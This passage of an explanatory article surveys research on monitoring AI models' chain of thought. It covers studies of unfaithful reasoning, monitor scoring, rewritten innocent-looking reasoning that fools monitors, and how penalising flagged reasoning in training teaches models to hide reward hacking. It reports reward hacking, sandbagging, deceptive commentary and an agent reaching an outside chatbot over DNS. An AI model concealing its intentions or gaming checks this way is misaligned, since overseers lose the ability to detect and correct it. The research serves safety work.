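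In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk based on the position paper, Korbak replied that researchers overstate the problem by concentrating on tasks that don't need a chain of thought. A model needs no working memory to use a hint that the answer is A. Leaving the hint out shows that its habit of thinking out loud is unreliable, but not that it could hide reasoning it had to write down. Anthropic expressed the same reservation about its own study and suggested that models might have to reveal their reasoning on harder tasks.

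METR tested this by making the clues harder. For each clue, it estimated how likely a model was to work out the answer without writing anything. It called a clue trivial if that likelihood was at least 99%, and said the clue required a chain of thought if the likelihood was at most 1%. The three clues METR copied from Anthropic were trivial for every model it tested. One of its harder clues was an email exchange about a riddle in which a donkey bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and leaves 8. The reader has to add 4 to the original length, which gives 15. When a clue required a chain of thought, the 2025 models almost always wrote out the steps, though they often didn't admit to using a clue.

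This seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that its models were less faithful on harder questions. But the hints in that comparison were just as simple for the harder questions as for the easier ones. A model that can't answer a hard question has more reason to rely on a hint, but it doesn't need to write more to use the hint than it would on an easy question.

Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind came to a similar conclusion in 2025 with Google's Gemini models. The models often followed simple hints without saying so. They seldom followed hints that took some computation to decode, and when they did, they reasoned about them openly. Dhoot and Hao repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families, using 60 questions. With simple hints, every model chose the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint 3 to 38 percentage points more often than it would have chosen that answer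 anyway. With complex hints, the largest increase was 5 points. Dhoot and Hao point out that the experiment can't show whether the models ignored the complex hints because they couldn't decode them or because they were less inclined to use them.

Dhoot and Hao then measured how much worse each model became at decoding various hints when it had to answer immediately. Whether a model needed a chain of thought depended on the model as well as the task. Most models needed one to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't. A developer who shows that one model needs a chain of thought for a task therefore can't assume that the next model will too.

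Models that could have decoded a hint silently usually still reasoned about it openly. The rate of concealment stayed below 30% for every combination of model and task. Some of the reassuring evidence on hard clues may therefore reflect a propensity to reason openly, which the models were given no reason to override in these experiments.

### Whether the reasoning causes the answer

*the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes how Turpin and colleagues in 2023 rejected the intuitive picture in which a question leads to reasoning and the reasoning leads to the answer. They compared similar questions that differed in a feature that biased the model. The feature changed the answers, but the reasoning never mentioned it, so it must have influenced the answers by another route.

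*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes the objection further. Training rewards a model for getting the answer right, and the model can do that without following the reasoning it wrote down. Training therefore gives readers no reason to assume that the text reports the process it accompanies. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. In the extreme case, the text would be epiphenomenal, a by-product with no effect on the process behind it.

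A monitor can still learn from reasoning text that has no effect on what the model does. A model that writes "Let's hack" after it has already settled on a hack reveals its intention. But it could equally have left the sentence out. Overseers can draw conclusions from the absence of such text only if the model needs to write it to get its result, so the argument from necessity does require the chain of thought to have a causal role.

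Researchers can test whether a model is still working out its answer as it writes. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) cuts a chain of thought off after each sentence and asks the model for its answer, to find the point where the answer stops changing. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares probes trained to predict the model's final answer from its activations with a monitor that tries to tell from the text which answer the model has reached. On questions that mainly tested recall, the probes could predict DeepSeek-R1's answer long before the monitor could. On graduate-level science questions, its text and activations moved towards the answer at nearly the same pace. The average difference between the two rates was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions, where 0 means the text kept up perfectly. For GPT-OSS-120B, the difference only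 fell from 0.435 to 0.227, so a good deal of its reasoning remained what Boppana and colleagues call performative, even on the science questions.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted an error in one step of a model's reasoning, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. With Gemma-2-9B, a small model, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics and 40.9% on a collection of hard reasoning problems. The two sets contained different kinds of planted error, but the difference remained when Jia and Mu altered numbers in both. Altered numbers caused wrong answers about 16 times as often in multi-step arithmetic as in the grade-school problems.

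Jia and Mu see a dilemma for monitoring. On easy tasks the model ignores its own reasoning, and on hard ones it follows a faulty step before a monitor can intervene. The problem on hard tasks is mostly that the monitor acts too late to stop a mistake. The model's dependence on what it has written still helps with detecting a plan.

The results were less clear for a small model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. Planted errors spread less often, and task difficulty made less difference. The model may still have been using its chain of thought. If it writes "wait, the problem says 3, not 7" and goes on to the right answer, it has read the faulty step and used the text to correct it.

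## How much misbehaviour does reading the reasoning catch?

METR's monitor caught 99.3% of the runs in which a model used a planted clue, but a developer also needs to know how well monitoring works on other behaviour and whether the next model will be harder to read. Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI built a suite of tests for this in *Monitoring Monitorability*. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the suite's 13 evaluations in 24 environments, which cover deception, sandbagging, reward hacking, bias and flattery, as well as ordinary problem-solving in which the model does nothing wrong.

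### Finding out what the model did

To grade a monitor's judgement, researchers need to know what happened in each run without relying on the reasoning the monitor reads. OpenAI's suite gets this information in three ways.

Intervention evaluations change one thing in the model's surroundings and measure how its behaviour responds. For example, a model might pick option B in 6 of 30 attempts at a question, and in 24 of 30 after researchers add a hint pointing to B. The hint raises the rate from 0.2 to 0.8, so its total effect is 0.6. Dividing 0.6 by 0.8 gives 0.75, so the hint accounts for about three quarters of the B answers in the hinted runs, or 18 of the 24. The researchers can't tell which 18, because the model would sometimes have picked B anyway. But if a monitor finds signs of the hint's influence in only 9 of the 24, it has missed at least half of the answers the hint caused.

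Process evaluations use tasks that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a mathematics problem that requires a certain theorem. Human experts list these ways in advance. If the model gets the right answer, it must have used one of them, and the monitor has to work out which steps it took.

In outcome-property evaluations, researchers can check the result directly. For example, a programming task may come with tests that contradict its instructions, so that no solution that follows the instructions can pass. A program that passes must have exploited the tests, and the monitor has to predict this from the model's reasoning or actions.

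### Two error rates in one score

OpenAI's g-mean² score is the true positive rate times the true negative rate. A monitor that catches 90% of reward hacks and clears 80% of honest runs scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that catches 40% and clears 90% scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, only a little better than a monitor that flags half of all runs at random, which scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A simple average of the two rates would give the weaker monitor a higher score of 0.65.

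The score gives missed hacks and false alarms equal weight. A monitor that catches 80% of hacks and clears 90% of honest runs also gets 0.72, but it raises half as many false alarms as the one that catches 90% and clears 80%. That difference may matter a lot to developers who have to deal with the alarms.

### What the reasoning adds

OpenAI found most leading reasoning models of 2025 "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". Monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions in almost every setting. However, scores were very low on Scruples, which tests whether reasoning about flattery is monitorable. Agreeing with a user probably takes little reasoning, so a model has little need to write it down.

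*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) suggests how much a monitor can miss by reading only the answers. The study gave misleading hints to open-weight models. In 55.4% of the cases in which a model's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, its answer did not. The figure was over 90% for Step-3.5-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, although some of Step's answers had been cut short. The reverse, in which only the answer mentioned the hint, occurred just 0.5% of the time. In 11.8% of cases the models acknowledged the hint in neither place, so reading the reasoning would not have helped.

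Influence can also be harder to detect when a prompt hints at what the user hopes to hear instead of stating it. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compared explicit and implicit versions of the same influence in four settings. The implicit versions still changed the models' behaviour, but the monitor's detection rate fell by more than 40 percentage points in two settings and by 11 in another. OpenAI's suite includes both kinds of influence but tests them on different tasks, which makes it hard to separate the effect of implicitness from the effect of the task.

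Longer reasoning generally made models easier to monitor. OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs. It rose early and then changed little, which suggested that outcome-based training at that scale did not materially harm it. However, this evidence comes from only two runs, and OpenAI warned that much larger ones might turn out differently. GPT-6 Astra has since scored lower than earlier models on OpenAI's standard monitorability tests, and a later study co-written by Pachocki found that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling their reasoning.

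### The monitorability tax

A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its thinking without writing it down. To test whether size reduces monitorability, OpenAI pretrained a family of models to predict text, using amounts of computation that varied by a factor of about 100, and then gave them all the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and programming.

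Larger models also solve more problems, so OpenAI varied how long each model reasoned in order to compare models at equal levels of capability. A small model that reasoned for a long time could match a large one that reasoned briefly, and the small model was usually easier to monitor.

OpenAI calls the price of choosing the smaller model a monitorability tax. Suppose a large model solves 80% of a set of problems with brief reasoning, and a smaller one needs three times as much computation to do the same. A developer who insists on 80% pays the tax in computation. If the developer is willing to spend that extra computation either way, the large model could use it to think longer and might reach 82%. Choosing the smaller model then costs two percentage points of capability. (These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's results had the same shape, with a small loss of capability buying a large gain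 in monitorability.)

OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was noticeably off the trend, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the pattern. The capability tests covered the same three subjects as the training. The comparison also left out waiting time, which could rule out a small, slow model for some uses even if the amount of computation were acceptable.

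### Better monitors and further questions

Developers can also give the monitor more computation. When OpenAI had different monitors read the same GPT-5 Thinking transcripts, larger and more capable monitors generally did better, and those that were reasoning models improved when they thought for longer. In a separate comparison on o4-mini, a small reasoning model, extra thinking helped a monitor more if it could see the chain of thought than if it saw only actions. A monitor that sees only actions has less evidence to reason about and soon runs out of things to infer.

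Another option is to question the agent after it has finished. OpenAI kept the original conversation and reasoning in context and asked questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" The agent wrote new reasoning before replying, and the monitor read that as well. This improved monitorability on average across four OpenAI reasoning models, especially when the agent had originally thought only briefly. Asking repeatedly improved it further.

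Monitors gained less from the agents' replies to follow-up questions than from the reasoning before those replies. OpenAI concluded that the models were not forthcoming with the user but revealed more while thinking about what to say. Since the questions are asked after a run, a developer can reserve them for runs that already look suspicious. OpenAI tried only a few wordings of the questions and describes the results as preliminary.

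### How many alarms are real

A monitor with an excellent score can still raise more alarms than a developer can handle. Suppose an agent does a million jobs and misbehaves in 100 of them. A monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate scores 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89. It catches 90 of the 100 jobs with misbehaviour. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which adds 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

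| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Innocent runs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All runs | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

If a person spent ten minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all would take nearly 1,700 hours. Automatic responses would take far less work. Repeating every flagged job would add about 1% to the number of runs, which many developers could accept if the agent had not yet done anything irreversible. They could also pass the alarms to a slower, more careful monitor. If that monitor also caught 90% of bad runs and wrongly flagged 1% of innocent ones, and its errors were unrelated to the first monitor's, about 81 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain, few enough for people to read them all. In practice the errors will overlap, since both monitors read the same text and the same excuse can mislead both.

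A developer who only wants to discover that a problem exists can tolerate more false alarms than one trying to prevent every instance. Investigating 300 of the 10,089 alarms, chosen at random, would give the developer about a 93% chance of finding at least one real case, which might be enough to reveal a pattern of misbehaviour to study. But it would not prevent the harm if one of the ten missed runs destroyed a hospital's records.

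A monitor's flags are more likely to be correct when the behaviour it looks for is common. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports results from a chain-of-thought monitor run on conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged deception, some of it minor, in about 4.8% of responses from the earlier model o3 and 2.1% of those from GPT-5 Thinking. On a set of conversations with known labels, 81% of its flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive responses. At the 2.1% rate, a million GPT-5 Thinking responses would produce 21,000 flags, of which about 17,000 would be correct if the 81% also held in real use. The share of correct flags would be lower if deception were rarer in real conversations than in the labelled set.

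### When the reasoning reassures the monitor

An agent's account of its work can also mislead a monitor that relies on it. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reported for *Science News* on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue to misbehaviour. Shiromani and Richter (2026), in *A False Average*, measured how badly monitoring fails in this situation.

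Shiromani and Richter started with 1,095 reward hacks from programming tasks that an agent had carried out by typing commands. Each record contained the commands, their outputs and the agent's running commentary. About 77% of the hacks were detectable from the commands and outputs alone. The researchers call the other 251 reasoning-dependent, because a monitor given the commentary caught them and another given only the commands and outputs missed them.

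A language model then rewrote the commentary to sound like honest engineering, leaving every command and output unchanged. On a sample of 209 reasoning-dependent hacks, a monitor from a different model family caught 96% before the rewrite and 4% after it, or 11% after it if instructed to be sceptical. Merely paraphrasing the commentary lowered the catch rate only from 91% to 85% on a smaller sample, so the large drop came from hiding the intention rather than from the editing itself.

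In a random sample of all the hacks, the same rewriting lowered the catch rate only from 98% to 73%. Most of those hacks were still visible in the commands. A developer who saw only the overall figure would have little idea that the monitor had become almost useless on the cases where the reasoning mattered most. Shiromani and Richter therefore want researchers to report results on those cases separately.

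The rewritten accounts were hard to refute because they accurately described what had happened. In one example, the agent correctly said that it had copied a repository, that the files matched and that it had left no processes running. Only its stated reason for choosing that solution was false, so a monitor that checked the commentary against the outputs found no contradiction.

Telling a monitor to ignore the commentary and judge only the commands didn't work either. Its average suspicion score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.84 with the original commentary and 0.14 with the rewritten one, even though the commands were identical. Showing the monitor examples of the trick raised its catch rate to 20%, and giving it a correct solution to compare with the agent's work raised the rate to 48%. Shiromani and Richter think a reliable defence would probably have to check the work independently.

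Agents working by themselves reduced detection much less. Shiromani and Richter told three current agents to cheat on 27 tasks and make their commentary sound innocent, which produced 127 successful hacks. The monitor caught all of them, and still caught 124 after a separate model rewrote the commentary. It could detect most of these hacks from the actions. Its alarm threshold was also low, and it wrongly flagged 8% of honest solutions by two of the agents and 26% of those by the third, GPT-5.4.

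These monitors read the commentary that agents display with their commands, which can differ from the hidden chain of thought. For 13 of the live hacks, the actions were less revealing and there was a record of the hidden reasoning, or a summary of it in GPT-5.4's case. At a stricter threshold, the monitor caught 11 of the 13 from the hidden reasoning and five from the rewritten commentary. The sample is small and nobody had tried to disguise the hidden reasoning, but the result is a reason for developers to let their monitors read the hidden reasoning as well as the commentary shown to users.

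### Noise that looked like concealment

The tests themselves can also mislead. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) corrected a statistical problem in the intervention evaluations. It also released most of the datasets in OpenAI's suite and code for calculating g-mean², but left out some tests that used private or restricted data.

Even if a hint has no effect, the model will by chance choose the hinted answer more often with the hint than without it on about half of the questions. The original method kept every question with an apparent positive effect, so it penalised the monitor for failing to detect an influence that did not exist.

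The obvious remedy is to keep only questions with a large effect compared with the uncertainty in the measurement. But if researchers use the same runs to select questions and to score the monitor, they will favour questions on which chance exaggerated the effect. Guan and colleagues therefore divide the runs. With 30 attempts under each condition, they use 18 from each to decide whether a question qualifies, and the other 12 to calculate the score. A question qualifies if

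*estimated effect > 1.96 × its standard error*

where the standard error measures how much the estimate would vary by chance. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer in 4 of 18 runs without the hint and 13 of 18 with it. The effect is 0.50 and the threshold is about 0.28, so the question stays in. If the counts are 6 and 8, the effect is 0.11 and the threshold about 0.32, so it drops out.

This correction gave a less worrying explanation for why monitors had seemed to get worse at detecting sandbagging during a large reinforcement learning run, as though the model were learning to hide it. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging in response to the hint, and many of its remaining wrong answers were ordinary mistakes. From about step 600, fewer than 10% of questions passed the new filter, too few for OpenAI to report a score.

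### Wrong labels and missing cases

Even with the noise removed, a test of monitoring can mislead if its labels are wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports somewhat lower overall monitorability than for GPT-5 Thinking, with large falls on two tests, Memory and Anti-Scheming. In many of the Memory cases that OpenAI read by hand, the model's reasoning openly used a hint and the monitor flagged it. A separate grading model classified the final answer as not biased by the hint, so the test counted the flag as a false alarm, even though the monitor may well have been right about the reasoning.

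In Anti-Scheming, the monitor looked for generally suspicious behaviour while the grader looked for a specific failure, so they disagreed about cases such as a model that attempted misconduct and then admitted it. OpenAI said it would drop both tests from future system cards until it had improved them. Its explanation is plausible, but GPT-5.4 also wrote substantially shorter chains of thought than GPT-5 in these two tests, and shorter reasoning tends to be harder to monitor, so some of the decline may have been real.

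Test results can also rest on very few examples of misbehaviour. OpenAI reports a process or outcome-property result if there are at least three positive cases. With three, the detection rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The problem grows as models behave better, because there is less misconduct to find. Tests of harmless reasoning still work, but OpenAI does not know how well they predict the detection of real misconduct.

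Models may also recognise that they are being tested, and might then behave well, leaving no misbehaviour to catch, or reason differently than they would outside the test. OpenAI lists both this awareness and the limited realism of its tests as reasons the results may not carry over to ordinary use.

Real incidents have been fairly encouraging so far. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that agents that recently hacked other companies left plenty of evidence in their reasoning and in system logs. In another case he cites, an OpenAI agent used DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, though the run continued for another two and a half hours.

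Nobody can calculate a detection rate from such cases, because the known incidents are the ones that somebody noticed. Rein also warns that an agent might interfere with the systems that record and display its reasoning. A monitor could then read an innocent-looking transcript because the incriminating part never reached it.

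## Why does penalising bad reasoning teach concealment?

A developer whose monitor catches most cheating will be tempted to use it in training too. The developer could take away reward whenever the monitor detects that a model plans to tamper with a test, until the plans stop. OpenAI made the danger of this widely known with an experiment in March 2025. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) reports that the penalty in that experiment suppressed visible evidence of cheating faster than it suppressed the cheating itself.

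Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens whichever attempts score well, so it can teach a model to hide its plans in this way even if the model had no prior intent to deceive.

### How the act can outlive the words

Adding the monitor turns outcome-based training into direct supervision of reasoning. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, write the new reward as the task reward minus a penalty on the chain of thought. For a CoT-only monitor that either flags an attempt or lets it through, this gives

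*R(x, c, a) = R_task(x, a) − λ × M(x, c)*

where *x*, *c* and *a* are again the problem, the chain of thought and the answer or action. *M* is 1 if the monitor flags the attempt and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the penalty. The action affects only the first term and the chain of thought only the second. A model that cheats can therefore raise its total reward by changing nothing except what it writes.

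Suppose the model from the shipping example makes eight attempts, with a reward of 1 for passing the tests and a penalty of 1 if the monitor flags the attempt. In five attempts it tries to fix the bug, and two of the fixes work. In two others it writes in its reasoning that it will change the test file, then does, and the monitor flags both. In the last attempt it also changes the test file, but it writes only that the expected prices look out of date, and the monitor does not flag it. The two working fixes and the disguised cheat each score 1. The three failed fixes score 0, and so do the two open cheats, which lose the point they gained.

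Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the training algorithm in most of the experiments below, compares each attempt's score with the group average, which is 0.375 here. It makes the three attempts that scored 1 more likely, in proportion to their lead of 0.625, and the five that scored 0 less likely, in proportion to their deficit of 0.375. The successes and failures among the five honest attempts nearly cancel out, leaving an average of +0.025. The disguised cheat gets +0.625, which is 25 times the honest average.

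The algorithm applies the same adjustment to every token of an attempt, in both the reasoning and the action. Penalising the open cheats therefore makes changing the test file less likely, as the developer intended. But the disguised cheat contains the same act and makes it more likely. Over thousands of groups, the model can continue to change the test file while using wording that the monitor accepts. This can happen without the model having any information about the monitor. In Zhou and Tao's experiments, the monitors affected the model only through training.

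### When honesty pays better

To see which behaviour training eventually favours, suppose an honest attempt passes 40% of the time and the monitor never flags honest work. Cheating always passes, but the monitor flags it 95% of the time if the model states its plan and 10% of the time if the model conceals it. The reward for passing and the penalty for a flag are both still 1.

| Behaviour | Pass rate | Flag rate | Average reward |
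|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest attempt | 40% | 0% | 0.40 |
| Open cheat | 100% | 95% | 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 |
| Concealed cheat | 100% | 10% | 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 |

Without the penalty, open cheating would have scored 1. With it, honesty scores eight times as much as open cheating, but concealed cheating scores more than twice as much as honesty. A developer who compared only honesty and open cheating would expect the penalty to work.

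More generally, let *p* be the honest pass rate and *f* the rate at which the monitor flags cheating. An honest attempt earns *p* on average and a cheat earns 1 − *f*λ, so honesty wins when

*f × λ > 1 − p*

The left-hand side is the model's expected loss from cheating, and the right-hand side is the task reward it gains by cheating. With *p* at 0.4 and a penalty of 1, the monitor has to flag more than 60% of cheats, however the model words its reasoning, for the expected loss to exceed the gain.

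The monitor has to flag a larger share of cheats when the model is less able to do the task honestly. If the model can do a task 90% of the time, flagging just over 10% of cheats is enough. If it succeeds 10% of the time, the monitor has to flag more than 90%, and at a 1% success rate it has to flag more than 99%. So the incentive to conceal is greatest on work the model can't do honestly. If that work is also too hard for its overseers, they will struggle to notice the cheating by other means.

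Experiments roughly fit this picture. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on programming problems in which it could overwrite the function that ran the tests. The model wrote no chain of thought, so their monitors judged its answers or activations, but the incentives are the same. Passing earned 3 points, and code that compiled earned another 0.5. Against a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, a hack earned 0.8 points on average, while an honest attempt earned about 1.25, given a solve rate of about 35% and some false alarms. Training against such monitors produced the results this comparison predicts.

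Easier problems also reduced hacking. With no monitor, the model learned to hack in every run when it could initially solve about 20% of the problems, but in only 60% of runs when it could solve 49%. The simple formula doesn't predict this difference, because without a monitor cheating always scores at least as well as honesty. Wong and colleagues suggest that when the model often succeeds at the real task, training can reinforce those solutions before hacking becomes dominant.

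A developer might try to fix the example by raising the penalty. With a flag rate of 10%, the concealed cheat stops paying once the penalty exceeds 6. But a real monitor also flags some honest work. If it does so at a rate *g*, the condition becomes

*(f − g) × λ > 1 − p*

With false alarms on 5% of honest attempts, the penalty now has to exceed 12. At 12, an honest attempt earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the model would do better to fail quietly and score 0. A larger penalty also makes concealment more valuable. Hiding an open cheat gains the model 0.85 when the penalty is 1 and 10.2 when it is 12. If the model learns to make its cheating look as innocent as honest work, *f* equals *g*, and no penalty is large enough.

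### What the arithmetic leaves out

The example treats the flag rates as fixed, although training can change them. Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made their mistakes at random. These suppressed hacks at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because random mistakes give the model no pattern to exploit. A real monitor's mistakes follow patterns. It may, for example, tend to pass hacks that come with confident explanations, so attempts that happen to include them score well. When the monitor was a language model judge, 29% of hacks came with a block of explanation after the code, compared with 5% in training without a monitor.

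The same tricks worked on judges that had played no part in training. In three runs, the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and that of three other judges fell by 30% to 34%. A second monitor kept in reserve may therefore have already lost much of its value. More capable judges held up better when Wong and colleagues used them in training, so the drops could be partly due to weak judges.

The arithmetic also assumes that the model tries concealment, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that occurs. Each of Wong and colleagues' programming runs contained 102,400 attempts. If a model produced a concealed cheat once in a million attempts, a run would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one. At one in 10,000, it would contain about ten. Concealment can also develop gradually. If a slightly vaguer sentence makes the monitor slightly less likely to flag a cheat,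 training will favour it, and the next variation can be vaguer still.

Skaf and colleagues found that a model penalised for using certain words in its reasoning could learn to substitute others and keep using the same method, though text full of odd substitutes may still look strange to a reader. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) reports that models easily learn to hide a known message inside innocent-looking text, but have much more difficulty carrying out a computation in that form. Training is therefore more likely to produce an omission or a false explanation than a secret code that reads like ordinary prose.

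When a model needs its written reasoning as working memory, leaving steps out makes it less accurate. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, using simple equations such as 32*u* + 4 = 3044. The model earned reward for the right answer, and extra reward if a monitor reading its reasoning predicted that the answer would be wrong. A model with three billion weights learned to do some steps without writing them down. The monitor rejected almost all of its reasoning, but the model's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to nearly 60%.

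In the worked example, a concealed cheat that passed only 60% of the time would earn 0.60 − 0.10, or 0.50, which is still more than honesty earns. At a pass rate of 45%, it would earn 0.35, which is less. The need to reason in writing can therefore protect monitoring even under a penalty, as long as concealment lowers the model's pass rate enough. That protection may weaken as models improve, since a seven-billion-parameter model in the same experiment evaded the monitor almost completely without a comparable loss of accuracy.

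### Three tasks with a loophole

In their main experiments, Anwar and colleagues trained models with seven billion weights on three tasks with flawed checkers. In the programming task, the model was given two tests and could pass by writing code that worked only on those two, but a third, hidden test detected this. In the mathematics task, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. The third task was to translate a mathematical statement into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The checker only confirmed that the result compiled, so the model could pass with a trivially true statement unrelated to the original.

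Another seven-billion-weight model served as the monitor. It read the problem and the chain of thought, but not the answer, and judged whether the first model was cheating. In some runs only the flawed checker determined the reward. In others the model also earned more when the monitor judged it honest, which works in the same way as a penalty for a flag. These are the results at the end of training:

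| Task | Reward | Cheating | Genuine success | Monitor accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Programming | Checker only | 95.7% | 3.3% | 92.5% |
| Programming | Checker and monitor | 72.0% | 25.4% | 28.5% |
| Mathematics | Checker only | 99.1% | 0.6% | 31.9% |
| Mathematics | Checker and monitor | 96.9% | 1.4% | 6.4% |
| Lean translation | Checker only | 85.1% | 13.6% | 16.0% |
| Lean translation | Checker and monitor | 98.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

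The programming runs come closest to the worked example. For roughly the first 400 steps under the monitor, the model cheated less, as we would expect if it could only be honest or cheat openly. Then it learned to write reasoning that passed the monitor and went back to cheating.

The penalty reduced cheating by almost a quarter and made genuine solutions much more common, but the monitor missed most of the cheating that remained. Without the penalty, the monitor misjudged 7.5% of attempts, so it missed cheating in at most 7.5%. With the penalty, it misjudged 71.5%. Only 28% of those attempts were not cheats, so even if the monitor wrongly flagged all of that 28%, it must have missed cheating in more than 43% of all attempts. A developer who could discard flagged programs might well prefer the model trained without the penalty, because although it cheated more often, its cheating was visible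 in its reasoning.

On the other two tasks, the monitor performed badly even when it had no effect on the reward. The models wrote seemingly sincere reasoning and then gave an answer that exploited the loophole. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) also found that models of up to 120 billion parameters wrote uninformative reasoning when a flawed reward was applied only to their output, so concealment can arise without a penalty on the reasoning. Rewarding the model for satisfying the monitor still made matters worse.

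Lean translation is the most striking case, because the penalty was followed by more cheating. False alarms may explain this. When Anwar and colleagues trained a model with a reward for faithful translation, the same monitor was wrong about 21% of attempts, although only 7% were cheats, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 14% of all attempts. By the end of training under the penalty, it was flagging less than 1% of cheats. This would make *f* smaller than *g* in the condition above, so the penalty would fall more heavily on honest work than on cheating.

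The concealed reasoning was still legible and detailed. Another language model rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and for how fully it explained the answer. On the mathematics task, when the monitor's reward was added, legibility stayed near the maximum and the completeness score rose from 2.1 to 3.3, while the monitor's accuracy fell from 32% to 6%. A developer who checked only for clarity and detail would have thought the reasoning had improved.

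Several features of these experiments probably made concealment more common than it would be elsewhere. To help the models find the loophole, Anwar and colleagues first trained the programming model on a few examples of cheating and put hints in the mathematics prompt. They also kept only very hard mathematics problems. The monitor was no more capable than the model it watched, and a stronger one might have kept detecting cheating for longer. The pattern recurred on Lean translation with Gemma-4-12B-IT, a somewhat larger model from another family. Cheating reached 83% with the checker alone. With the monitor's reward added, it reached 98%, and the monitor's accuracy was under 2%.

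Small models are a poor guide to how often a frontier model would learn to conceal its reasoning. A frontier model can do more of the work honestly, which weakens the incentive to conceal. It can also produce a wider range of plausible explanations and do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes concealment easier to learn and use. The experiments show that the mechanism works, but they don't show which of these effects would be larger.

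Monitorability could also fall because a model gets worse at its task and writes more confused reasoning, which would mislead a monitor without concealing anything. *Reasoning under pressure* (MacDermott et al., 2025) addressed this by controlling for accuracy. Zhou and Tao report that training that worked against the monitor could still make the reasoning less monitorable, so a loss of ability can't account for the whole effect.

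### Why a quiet monitor proves little

A developer who adds a monitor to the reward will naturally use its readings to judge whether training worked. In the worked example, a model that cheated openly every time would set off the monitor on 95% of attempts. If the model learned to be honest, the rate would fall to 5%, the false alarm rate assumed earlier. If it learned to conceal its cheating, the rate would fall to 10%, which would also look like a great success.

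Zhou and Tao produced a version of this problem by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on programming tasks with one visible test. The model could cheat by writing the test's expected answer directly into the program. Since that answer is available before any reasoning, they treated settling on a final answer early as a sign of cheating.

Two of their monitors measured this by cutting the chain of thought short, having the model answer from that point, and comparing that answer with its final one. One monitor did this at five points, and the other only a quarter of the way through. An attempt lost reward if it settled on an answer earlier than other attempts at the same problem. Zhou and Tao trained three models against each monitor, changing only the random seed, which affects the model's starting state and the attempts it samples.

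At the end of training, the median suspicion score was zero in all six runs, but tests that the models had never seen exposed cheating. The share of programs that passed the visible test but failed a hidden one was 9% to 16% in three runs and 88% to 94% in the other three. The averages were no more helpful, since among the three runs against the simpler monitor, the one with the most cheating had the lowest average score.

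The cheating models had learned to delay the answer. In one run, the model began its reasoning in all 128 sampled attempts by promising to read the tests carefully. In 120 of them, it then wrote enough general planning to get past the part that the monitor checked, and then wrote a cheating program.

A third monitor, an activation probe, gave low readings for a different reason. They were almost zero from the first recorded step, before training could have taught the model anything, and every model trained with the probe ended up cheating at least 95% of the time. Zhou and Tao had validated the probe at the end of the program, but during training the software read it after an extra question and answer, where it gave no useful signal. A developer who looked only at the readings could have wrongly concluded that the model was behaving well.

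Unlike a typical CoT monitor, none of these monitors judged what the reasoning said. Zhou and Tao tried a language model as a judge, but it did no better than chance in a preliminary test, so they never trained against it. A low score was also unusually easy to reach, because the penalty always favoured later answers and the required format left room for padding. Three runs per monitor are too few to show how often training leads to concealment rather than honesty, but they do show that honest and dishonest models can end up with the same monitor reading.

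Zhou and Tao conclude that developers need a check on behaviour that is separate from the monitor's readings, which in their case was a set of hidden tests. Hidden tests work well for small programs, but a developer who had a reliable one for every task would have much less need of the monitor. For work that nobody can check, developers might be able to plant a few problems with known answers among the real ones, though a model that could recognise them might behave better on those than on the rest.

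### How much pressure is too much

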